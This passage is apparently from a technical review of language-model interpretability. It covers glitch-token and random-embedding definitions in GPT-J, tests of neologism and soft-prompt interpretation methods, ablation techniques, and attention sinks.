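The same reasoning explains the distances between tokens. Two perpendicular offsets of length 1 end $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$ apart, and the average distance in a sample of 10 million pairs was 1.419. Independent random offsets would also produce the narrow range of these distances, which Watkins had thought suggested some kind of repulsion between tokens.

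If GPT-J's 50,257 rows were independent and spread evenly around the origin, their centroid would be only about $2/\sqrt{50{,}257} \approx 0.009$ from it. The actual distance is almost 200 times as large, so the rows share a large component. This distance also makes it harder to explain the glitch tokens' position near the centroid by weight decay, which pulls rows towards zero. That explanation could still be right if the published rows include one vector added to every token and decay shrank only the part specific to each token.

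### Why the definitions change with distance

The Gaussian demonstration explains where the tokens are but not what GPT-J wrote about the random vectors. Several readers suggested that normalisation was responsible. GPT-J normalises the vector at the start of each layer, so a layer receives mainly its direction. Moving away from the centroid therefore turns the vector from a shared direction towards a random one. For a random vector at distance $r$, the angle $\theta$ to the centroid is roughly given by

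$$\tan\theta = \frac{r}{1.718}$$

This gives angles of 16 degrees at a distance of 0.5, 30 degrees at 1, 71 degrees at 5 and 88 degrees at 50. Most of the change in angle happens between distances of 0.5 and 10, where the definitions also become more varied.

Normalisation also fits another of Watkins's results. When he took random vectors around the origin instead of the centroid, the layered pattern disappeared, and vectors only 0.05 from the origin already gave very varied definitions. A short random vector still points in a random direction, and normalisation enlarges it before the model's first layer uses it.

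*Mapping the semantic void II*, the next post in the series, tracks how definitions change along straight lines from a token towards the centroid and away from it. A word's definition can persist far outwards, because moving in that direction keeps the part of the vector specific to the token. When Watkins moved sideways, staying at the same distance from the centroid, almost nothing of the definition remained beyond a distance of 1 from the token, where the cosine similarity between the original and new offsets from the centroid is 0.5.

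Beyond 500, the angle changes by less than 0.2 degrees, so it can't explain why the definitions become less varied again. One possible cause is the vector's length. Each layer adds its output to the running vector, and if that vector has a length of several thousand, the additions barely change it, so the later layers can't process the position normally. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Defining an empty string

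As a simpler control, Watkins then left the quotation marks empty, so that the prompt read "A typical definition of '' would be", and inserted no vector. At temperature 0, GPT-J answered "a person who is a member of a group", which was also the most common definition it gave for the random vectors.

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extends the study to sixteen base models, meaning models without chat training. They include three with GPT-2's vocabulary, seven Pythia models and four OpenLLaMA models. Watkins asked each to define 50 random vectors at each of a range of distances, usually 17. Many of the same phrases came back:

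- Nine models defined at least one vector as "a person who is not a member of the clergy".
- Ten did the same with a non-member of the Church of England.
- Eight did so with a non-member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Two Pythia models also gave the last of these answers for the empty string. The base version of GPT-4 defined the empty string as a person outside the clergy. With more random sampling, its definitions also included small round pieces of metal and objects with holes in them.

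The empty-string prompt contains only ordinary tokens, so these results show that unusual vectors aren't needed to produce the definitions. Watkins argued that the results therefore rule out a central role for normalisation. But normalisation can still affect how much information the model receives from a vector, and so how often it gives a default definition.

### What the shared defaults mean

The simplest explanation is that the model is guessing. The prompt calls for a definition but gives no usable information about the word, so the model writes whatever is most likely to appear in a definition. Many nouns are defined as "a person who …", and mentioning a group is an easy way to continue that phrase.

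One reader used this idea to explain contradictory definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing". On this account, the model begins with a general noun and a condition, then attends to the word to fill in the condition but gets no information from it. It then repeats the noun, because repetition is one of the simplest patterns that language models learn. The reader predicted that blocking attention to the first "thing" would produce a sensible condition. This would be a good test, but the discussion contains no result.

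Watkins agrees that the models behave like someone guessing the meaning of a word they can't see. But he had expected them to define an empty string as silence, absence or nothing, and none did. He thinks the guesses, taken together, may reveal something about how the models organise their knowledge of the world. He also doubts that word frequencies can explain the guesses. When the models named a political party, it was almost always a communist one, and they mentioned the Church of England far more often than the Roman Catholic Church, although English texts surely discuss American parties and Catholicism often.

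The relevant comparison, however, is how often each phrase follows the prompt's wording, not how often it appears overall. "Communist Party" is a stock phrase after "a member of the", whereas people usually write "a Democrat" or "a Catholic" for members of those groups. "The Church of" has few common continuations apart from "England" and "Jesus Christ". Consistent with this, Watkins found that GPT-4's base version, given an extended prompt, continued with "of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" over 30% of the time and with "of England" in almost all other cases. Pythia's training data is public, so anyone could count how often these phrases follow "a person who is not a member of".

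The defaults also depend on the wording of the prompt. Close to the centroid, "A typical definition of" led to definitions about people and groups, but "According to the dictionary" led to "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time. Naming the Oxford English Dictionary changed this to "'to be' or 'to have'". In the GPT-4 experiment, the references to Latter-day Saints disappeared when Watkins used single quotation marks instead of double ones. If the definitions reflected a fixed set of concepts in the embedding space, they should not change from nouns to verbs when the question is reworded. Farther from the centroid, the different prompts gave more similar results, but all three asked for a definition.

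Agreement between sixteen models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Pythia models and GPT-J were trained on versions of the same dataset. A reader who tried the empty string on Cosmo-1B, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, got "the set of all functions from X to Y". This is only one reply, but it suggests that a different kind of training text leads to a different default definition.

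On both readings, the defaults contain information about a model, either about its concepts or just about how definitions are phrased in its training data. The effects of wording favour the second reading. On either reading, we can't learn anything about a particular vector from the default it produces.

When asked about glitch tokens, GPT-3 defined " davidjl" as someone who does not belong to a certain religion, " SolidGoldMagikarp" as someone outside the dominant culture, and "inventoryQuantity" as a small round ornament. These definitions resemble GPT-J's, and an investigator who wants to know what the tokens mean should conclude that the prompt revealed no clear content in them. Watkins took the resemblance as a sign that GPT-3 had a similar layered structure. Before interpreting an opaque token's definition, it is worth collecting the model's answers for the empty string, a reserved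 token, and random vectors as far from the centroid as that token.

### Low temperature and unlikely phrases

A definition can look oddly specific because of how its words are sampled. At temperature $T$, each candidate for the next token has a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its original probability. At 0.33, the setting for some of the GPT-4 examples, a token that was three times as likely as another becomes about 28 times as likely. At 0, sampling always returns the most likely token.

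If the most likely word has a probability of 60% at each step of a twelve-word phrase, the whole phrase has a probability of $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%, yet the model writes it every time at temperature 0. One reader suggested that the reference to Latter-day Saints may have arisen this way, since each step is an obvious continuation but the result seems surprising. The reader expected sampling at temperature 1 to give a more representative set of definitions. An investigator can also calculate the probability of the complete phrase with the opaque token in the prompt, and again with the empty string in its place.

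### Choosing and counting striking outputs

With 50 vectors at each of 17 distances, a model produces 850 definitions. The sixteen-model study mostly lists the distances at which a phrase appeared, not how often it appeared. For GPT-J, the reference to Latter-day Saints is listed at a single distance, so it could have appeared in only one of the 850 definitions. The full outputs are available, but the lists alone don't show whether an answer was common or rare.

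The original GPT-J study counted themes, but Watkins chose the themes and their keywords after reading the definitions. He seems to have searched for the keywords as plain strings, since he put spaces around " sin " to keep it from matching parts of other words. Most keywords have no such spaces, so a plain string search would have counted "narrow" as a pointed thing because it contains "arrow", "whole" as a "hole", "ground" as "round", and "making" as a "king". The main finding about group membership doesn't depend on this, because few unrelated words contain "member", but the charted counts for rarer themes may be too high.

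Another post focused on one random vector whose neighbours had disturbing definitions about women. A reader asked how many unremarkable vectors Watkins had looked at first. Watkins replied that he had run hundreds of similar experiments and had not seen such a concentration elsewhere, and he shared all the definitions from around that vector. But if 1% of neighbourhoods look striking by chance, 300 experiments will turn up about three striking neighbourhoods. To test whether the pattern is more than chance, an investigator would have to write down the theme and its keywords, then count the keywords in new samples.

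### The " petertodd" study

The problems of wording, selection and missing controls all occur in Watkins's work on " petertodd", one of GPT-2's glitch tokens. *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (2023) reports on GPT-3 models, mainly davinci-instruct-beta, an early version trained to follow instructions. The models' poems and stories about the token tended to involve cruelty, tyranny and decay, while those about another glitch token, " Leilan", were more often about love and compassion. Watkins suggested that the two embeddings happened to point towards archetypes GPT-3 had learned from human culture, a trickster or shadow figure for " petertodd" and a mother goddess for " Leilan".

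Watkins noticed early on that replacing "Please can you" with "Can you please", or single quotation marks with double ones, could produce an entirely different reply. The model's replies also changed over time. In early 2023, one prompt asking it to repeat the token "?????-?????-" always led to the same failure. By the end of the year, the model repeated the token correctly about 97% of the time. OpenAI gave no explanation. Watkins suspected further training, and a reader suggested changes in hardware or software.

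Before OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models on January 4, 2024, Watkins ran a more systematic test on text-davinci-003, which often wrote about something else when asked to write about " petertodd". He combined 96 ways of making the request with 48 kinds of text, such as a poem or a warning, and recorded the five most likely tokens for the new subject in each of the 4,608 prompts. " Skydragon" and " Leilan" came first, each averaging about 22% of the top five tokens' combined probability. This design largely avoids selecting for striking replies, and the results show that the substitution did not depend on one particular prompt.

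The test doesn't show that " petertodd" and " Leilan" have a special connection, because it didn't include other glitch tokens. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" also led to " Leilan" in the same prompts, " Leilan" would be a common substitute for tokens the model couldn't read. Nobody outside OpenAI can now run that comparison, and nobody outside could have tested random vectors either, because GPT-3's embeddings were never public.

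*Exploring the petertodd Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* uses models that share GPT-3's vocabulary and are still available. Results from them can't confirm what " petertodd" did in GPT-3, and GPT-J doesn't seem to have the same associations with it. A reader used an automatic search to find prompts that made GPT-2 write the token. The text that followed was about blockchains and proof of work, in the style of chat logs between Bitcoin developers, as we'd expect if the token came from a developer's username.

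## Checking the methods on tokens with a known function

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what the token " petertodd" meant in GPT-3, so outside researchers can't check whether the model's definitions of it are right. They can, however, test a method on tokens they have trained for a chosen purpose. If the method can't recover the function of such a token, there is little reason to trust it on one whose function is unknown.

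### Training a token for a purpose

Researchers usually make tokens with a known function by neologism learning, which trains one new embedding in an otherwise frozen model. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposed the method partly to reduce confirmation bias, arguing that a new word reminds researchers that a model's concept may differ from the similar human one. Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B-IT.

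The researchers copied each token's starting embedding from an ordinary word, "accurate" for the three behaviours about length and "single" for the other four. A strong model wrote three replies showing the behaviour for each of 700 questions, giving 2,100 training examples. The researchers paired these with replies showing Gemma's default behaviour, then measured the trained token's effect on 100 new questions.

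The training loss compares the two replies. Let $r_c$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen reply is than under the original model, and $r_d$ the same for the default reply. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_c - r_d)\big) - \log\sigma(\beta r_c)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first term favours the chosen reply over the default one, and the second makes the chosen reply itself more likely.

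Gemma can take the new token as input but can't output it, because the output side has no entry for it. The token's function also depends on the wording of the prompt. Five of the tokens closed an average of 101% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples with the prompt's original wording, but only 75% with other wordings. Training for more steps on many wordings raised the 75% to 96%. The token's function is therefore known best for prompts like those in training.

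Training could also give the new embeddings unusually high norms, so a high norm doesn't necessarily mean that a token was common in a huge collection of text.

### Plug-in evaluation

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what each token meant, although none of the training examples had described the behaviour. They asked for synonyms, and they also asked 12 questions about what answers showing the behaviour are like, their tone, and what instruction would produce them. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to condense the 12 replies into one long description.

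To check these answers, they used plug-in evaluation, which replaces the token in the prompt with the synonym or description and measures the behaviour again. The score is the share of the gap closed:

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}$$

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 787.1 words and the short training examples 90.1. With the token for short answers, the average was 54.0 words, so the score is $733.1/697.0$, or 105%. For flattery, refusals and wrong answers, another model rated each reply from 1 to 10. These are the results:

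| Trained behaviour | Token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
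| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Single synonyms did poorly. First synonyms averaged 25%, but only 15% without "statement", which worked well for single-sentence answers.

The long descriptions did much better on average, but one clearly failed. The token for "like" raised that word from its normal 0.3% of Gemma's output to 9.3%, while the token's description raised it to only 3.1%. The description specified a solitary, awkward tone and simple sentences, and mentioned "like" only as one of several fillers.

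Even that mention may not have come from what Gemma had learned about the token. Each of the 12 questions also contained the request that triggers the behaviour, so Gemma's replies were full of the word "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up this pattern and included it in the description.

The same could have happened with flattery. Gemma's answers about what flattery-token responses are like described them once as robotic and overly formal, and twice as playful ways of avoiding a direct answer. Its answer about their tone was closer, mentioning "playful admiration". But most of its replies also complimented the user, and Gemini's description begins with an instruction to compliment the user. To separate the effect of Gemma's descriptions from that of the compliments, an investigator could give Gemini only ordinary replies produced with the token. If the resulting description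 scores just as well, asking Gemma about the token added nothing.

A high score also doesn't prove that a description matches the trained behaviour, because plug-in evaluation measures only the property that the investigator chose to score. For wrong answers, the training examples were supposed to be flawed answers to the question, but the description told Gemma to reply often with a random word or a string of characters. A judge would rate such replies as very wrong, which may explain the score of 127%.

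### When the right word fails

A low score can be misleading too. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new embedding in Llama 3.1 8B on definitions instead of examples of behaviour. One token stood for recasting, a technique in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. They replaced the word "recasting" with the token in eight generated definitions and trained only its embedding. They then asked Llama to act as an English tutor and counted how often it recast 215 pupils' answers that contained mistakes:

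| Instruction | Recasts |
|---|---|
| Use the technique (new token) | 62% |
| No instruction about corrections | 23% |
| Avoid the technique (new token) | 20% |
| Use the technique ("recasting") | 17% |
| Use the technique ("recasting", with all the definitions) | 94% |

"Recasting" correctly names the token's function, but as an instruction it produced fewer recasts than no instruction. Llama mostly corrected the mistakes openly instead. The right answer would therefore have failed plug-in evaluation. This may also explain some of the low scores for Gemma's synonyms, since a word can describe a behaviour correctly without being an effective instruction.

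The full definitions produced more recasts than the token, but they also made Llama recast 82% of the answers that had no mistakes, compared with 41% for the token. An investigator who scored only the answers with mistakes would have missed this difference.

Sastre and Rosá also tested what a definition can recover when a token stands for a thing. They generated a long encyclopedia article about an invented Austral Tower in Montevideo and trained a token on it. Llama's answers about the token consistently described a landmark tower linked to that city, but the names, dates and heights were often wrong. They used only ten prompts and didn't score the results, but the test suggests that even when a token carries information, the general theme of a definition is more reliable than its details.

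### Machine-only synonyms

In an informal experiment before their main study, Hewitt and colleagues found a word that seems wrong but works. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a single-sentence token, and the word closed 65% of the gap. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that people would not expect.

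Gemma's full reply helps explain the word "lack". It described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and then listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and similar words. That meaning was made up, but "lack" is a reasonable synonym for it. The made-up meaning may still reflect something about the token, such as leaving out everything after the first sentence.

Gemini never received the trained embedding, so the effect on Gemini must come from how it interprets the phrase "a lack answer", perhaps as a request for an answer with something missing. The result therefore shows that two models interpret an odd phrase in a similar way, but it doesn't establish that "lack" describes the token.

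Some of Gemma's other suggestions for single-sentence answers had little effect. The average was 42.8 sentences with "record", almost the same as the normal 42.9, and 37.1 with "citation". But if even 10% of ordinary nouns shortened answers as much as "lack", a list of ten random nouns would contain at least one such word 65% of the time. Testing a few hundred random nouns in the same prompt would show how often unrelated words shorten answers, and so how surprising the result for "lack" is.

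### Synonyms for the starting word

Each new embedding began as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, and some of that word's meaning may have survived the training. These are the starting words and the synonyms that Gemma gave after training:

| Trained behaviour | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | "accurate" | exact, precise, accurate, identical |
| Single-sentence answers | "accurate" | statement, declaration, citation, verbatim |
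| Long answers | "accurate" | detailed, extensive, lengthy, voluminous |
| Frequent use of "like" | "single" | solitary, lone, isolated, single, alone |
| Flattery | "single" | unmatched, unrivaled, unique, individual |
| Refusals | "single" | ineffective, unproductive, component, unit |
| Wrong answers | "single" | small, tiny, little, mini, micro |

The lists for short answers and for "like" contain only synonyms of the starting word and the word itself. The lists for flattery and refusals seem to reflect both the starting word and the training. For instance, "unrivaled" fits both "single" and flattery, while "unit" fits only "single". None of the words for wrong answers describe errors. Only the list for long answers clearly describes the training rather than the starting word.

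This comparison is an interpretation of the tables published by Hewitt and colleagues, who don't make it themselves. Other readers might sort some of the words differently, but Gemma's longer replies support the comparison. After listing synonyms for the "like" token, Gemma began generating text about the word "single", and for the single-sentence token it generated an example of an "accurate" answer.

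The starting word can also raise the plug-in scores. The embedding started from "accurate", which by itself closed 27% of the gap for short answers. "Exact", Gemma's first synonym, closed 36%, only 9 points more.

Two controls would settle whether the synonyms describe the training. The first is to ask for synonyms before training, while the token's embedding is still an exact copy of the one for "accurate". Synonyms that the model gives both before and after training are not evidence about the training. The second is to train the same behaviour several times, starting from the embedding of a different, unrelated word each time. Synonyms that appear every time would describe the behaviour, and those that change with the starting word would describe that word.

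A partial replication by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, gives some evidence that synonyms can reflect the training. They trained two tokens in Mistral 7B, both starting from "general". The token for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the one for child-friendly answers closed 69.2%. Mistral's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct" for the short-answer token and "childlike" and "uncomplicated" for the child-friendly one, which fit the trained behaviours and not the starting word.

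Some trace of the starting word remained, though. In two of the three lists for short answers, Mistral added that the words were similar in meaning to "Average", which is closer to "general" than to "brief". Some questions also worked much better than others. When asked for an instruction that would cause its short answers, Mistral twice recommended taking a deep breath. Park and colleagues prepared descriptions for a plug-in evaluation, but their results table has no scores for them, so the replication covers the training method but not the test of the descriptions.

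### Learned prompts with misleading neighbours

Researchers can also train a sequence of vectors, called a soft prompt, and place it before a model's input. These vectors need not match any vocabulary entries. To interpret a soft prompt, an investigator can replace each vector with its nearest token and read the result as text.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this text can be completely unrelated to the prompt's function. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, while also pulling the vectors towards the embeddings of an arbitrary text $t$. For a prompt $p$ of $L$ vectors, they minimised

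$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - E(t)\|^2}{L}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the error on the task, $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of the text, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. They used 62 texts, consisting of instructions for other tasks and random sentences. They compared each prompt's accuracy with that of a prompt of the same length trained without the pull:

| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with it | Overlap of nearest tokens with the unrelated text |
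|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

The nearest tokens to one prompt, which sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, spelled out an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. The nearest tokens to another prompt, for rating film reviews, formed a line of computer code. Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task reduced accuracy by an average of 1.6% relative to the unrestricted prompts, about the same as the 1.4% reduction from pulling them towards unrelated texts.

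This is possible because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token. Training can change a vector without changing its nearest token, and the model's many layers can turn small differences in the input into large differences in the output.

The experiment shows that nearest tokens can mislead, but Khashabi and colleagues set out to make them misleading. Their attempt worked poorly for very short prompts. With only four vectors, the overlap with the unrelated text stayed below 60%. They didn't test prompts of just one vector, the case closest to a vocabulary token.

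Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem without trying to produce it. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, they trained soft prompts that give a model the skills of a more heavily trained version. Across six models, 84–100% of the vectors were still closest to the token they started from, although in five of those models the vectors had moved far from it, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25–0.34.

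These two facts are compatible because a high-dimensional space has so many directions. If a vector had 2,880 components and the vocabulary had 200,000 tokens in random directions, the most similar unrelated token would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08. A starting token at 0.3 is still easily the nearest, even though most of the vector now points elsewhere. The nearest neighbour therefore reflects where training started, much as "accurate" and "single" seem to show through in Gemma's synonyms. Ordinary vocabulary entries usually start from random values, so this error mainly affects tokens added later and initialised from a word.

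Nearest neighbours can sometimes be informative. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studies soft prompts in models that process both images and text. It reports that replacing each learned vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the soft prompts' improvement. When the vectors had to stand in for the name of an object, their nearest image patches showed that object. When the name was already in the query, the vectors acted as general instructions and no longer matched the object's patches. Neighbours may therefore be more informative when a vector replaces something the model already represents. The replacement test applies plug-in evaluation to the neighbours, so it is also a useful check on any neighbour list.

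### Describing learned prompts in words

Methods for describing a model's internal vectors can also be tested on soft prompts. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) adapts Patchscopes for this purpose in a method called InSPEcT, which copies the vectors into a prompt containing examples of task descriptions. The best descriptions named all of a task's classes, and they became more accurate as the soft prompt got better at the task.

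InSPEcT did not repeat this success in a larger test. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) built 5,500 small classification datasets with five labels each and trained a soft prompt for each dataset. InSPEcT recovered none of the labels on held-out datasets. For a prompt that distinguished musical instruments, it described the task as deciding whether Shakespeare or Marlowe had written a text. The description was fluent but wrong, much like the default definitions that GPT-J gave for random vectors.

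Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into words, and it recovered 80% of the labels. Guessing can't explain this, since each dataset had its own set of labels. But the training requires many solved examples, and nobody has a collection of opaque tokens with known meanings.

On a broader set of language tasks, they used the translations as prompts and measured how closely the model's output matched the correct answers. The translations retained about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT. These figures partly reflect the limits of written instructions, because human-written task descriptions didn't do much better. A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the human-written description of the same task.

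### How often the methods succeed

For Gemma's seven tokens, one way to count successes is to ask how often a synonym or description produced at least half of the token's own effect. The results for soft prompts use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First synonym | 7 trained tokens | succeeded for 1 |
| Best of several synonyms | 7 trained tokens | succeeded for 3 |
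| Long description | 7 trained tokens | succeeded for 6 |
| Nearest token | soft prompts in 6 models | gave the starting token for 84–100% of vectors |
| InSPEcT | soft prompts for held-out language tasks | kept 13% of performance |
| Trained translator | soft prompts for held-out language tasks | kept 32% of performance |

Long descriptions have performed best, but that result comes from seven simple behaviours in one model, all of which people already have words for. A soft prompt studied by Zhang and colleagues suggests that other functions are harder to put into words. It brought a model's predictions on mathematics problems 86.8% of the way to those of its more heavily trained version, while written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

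Comparing the model's predictions with and without this prompt was more informative than reading the words nearest to it, which had not revealed what the prompt did. The prompt made "?", "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, which is consistent with the model checking its intermediate results before moving on.

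## Removing or replacing a token to find its role

Plug-in evaluation tests a description by putting it in a token's place. An investigator without a description can remove the token, or replace it with something neutral, and see how the output changes. This measures the token's effect directly, while neighbour lists, probes and definitions mostly provide evidence about its content. The main difficulty is finding a neutral replacement, because the model processes whatever is put there, and its training may have included nothing similar.

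### Four ways to intervene

The simplest intervention is to delete the token's ID from the tokenized prompt. If the predictions change, the model depended on something about that position. But deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier, and deleting the first token puts another token first, which can matter more than losing the original token. Deleting other tokens from the same text shows how much change to expect from deletion in general.

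Swapping the token for a matched one keeps the text the same length, unlike the repairs in *GlitchPatch*, which replaced one token with several. The result reflects only the difference between the two tokens, so if the output doesn't change, they may both do the same job or both do nothing. A substitute that doesn't fit the sentence can also change the output just by making the text odd.

A more selective method is to leave the text alone and overwrite the vector at the token's position, either the embedding itself or the vector in a later layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the usual replacements:

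- zeros
- the average vector over a set of texts
- the vector from another text, known as resampling
- the constant vector that harms the model's predictions least
- the original embedding with random noise added

Zeros are easy to use, but there is no reason to expect them to have a neutral effect on a model. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a zero can act as a strong signal where it would be very unusual. Averages and resampled vectors are closer to what the model normally processes, but they also test something different. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) says they remove only the information that varies between texts.

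The average embedding can still be a strange input. In GPT-J it is close to the embeddings of glitch tokens, so replacing a word with it gives the model something very like a glitch token. Averages can also give the wrong answer when a layer isn't linear. Suppose an internal value is 1 in half of all texts and −1 in the rest, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 1, so resampling the value from another text correctly shows no effect, but replacing it with the average, 0, changes the result to 0.

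*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because each replacement is a vector the model has produced. But the combination of that vector with the rest of the text is still new, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any replacement creates a state the model would never reach on its own. Replacing with averages can do significantly more damage than replacing with zeros, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image classifiers. A token may also matter even if removing or replacing it changes nothing, because later layers sometimes compensate for what is missing.

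The most selective of the four interventions is to block attention to the token. Each attention layer contains several heads. For position $i$, a head gives every visible position $j$ a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and adds up their value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Attention weights come from a softmax, so they always sum to 1. If an investigator blocks token $k$, each remaining weight grows to $\alpha_{ij}/(1-\alpha_{ik})$. If token $k$ had 90% of the attention, the other weights become ten times as large, and this alone could change the output. Setting $v_k$ to zero instead removes the token's contribution without changing the weights in that layer. With either method, other positions may already have copied the token's information in an earlier layer.

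### The separator token in BERT

Attention weights are not a safe substitute for these interventions, because a token that receives a lot of attention may not be important. Control tokens illustrate the problem. BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in hidden words, uses a separator token to mark the end of each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, recorded the attention of all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Most inputs had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so an even spread would give separators about 1.6% of the attention, but they received over half in layers 6 to 10.

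Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. The behaviour of one head suggests this: the object of a verb attends to that verb with 86.8% accuracy, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. There was evidence against another explanation, that the separator collects a summary of its passage for other heads to read. If it did, its own attention should be spread over the passage, but more than 90% of it went to the two separators.

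To test this, they calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, changing that attention would have very little effect.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found the likely reason. A token's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the length of its transformed value vector. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. For BERT's separators, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separators' vectors were therefore short where they received high attention, so they passed on little information.

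This doesn't mean that BERT would work equally well without separators, because the gradient test estimates the effect of a tiny change in one weight while the others stay fixed. Removing the separators would cause the softmax to redistribute more than half of the attention in those layers to other tokens, whose vectors are not short.

### Attention sinks at the first token

Models that write text from left to right have a similar habit, but most of the attention goes to the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much this matters while trying to save memory on long texts. They let each new token attend only to the most recent ones, which blocked attention to the start of the text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

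| Model | Perplexity with only recent tokens | Perplexity with the first four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 5,158 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.12 |

To predict text thousands of words into a book, Llama-2-13B needs tokens in the opening positions, but it hardly matters which tokens they are. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model's perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original words. The first column alone could wrongly suggest that the opening words themselves are essential.

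*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) found sinks even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, as with BERT's separators. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and the rest to vectors of length 1, its output has a length of at most $0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19$. Removing the sink makes the remaining weights grow tenfold, so the length can reach 1. A head that was nearly inactive now makes a large change to the text's internal vectors, and this happens in many heads at once.

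Deleting a start-of-text marker can have the same result, depending on the model's training. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without a marker that always came first. When the marker was always present in training, removing it later raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900) and reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero. A model trained without a fixed marker formed its sink on whatever token came first and had a loss of 2.70.

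### Why sinks form

Most explanations of attention sinks start from the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention has to go somewhere. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights needn't sum to 1, and no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model must have sinks to perform well on certain tasks where a head should act only at a trigger token. A model with another kind of attention solved one such task without a sink.

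In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and added a gate that could turn attention heads down by scaling their outputs according to the current internal vector. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity stayed at about 10. A fixed gate, which couldn't respond to the text, left the share at 42.2%. This is good evidence that sinks let a model switch heads off when it has no gate to do so.

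It is less clear why models need so many inactive heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention repeatedly mixes information between positions, and that too much mixing would make the vectors at different positions indistinguishable. When they removed the start marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other positions much more. Larger models, which mix information in more layers, also have more sinks. The share of heads that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

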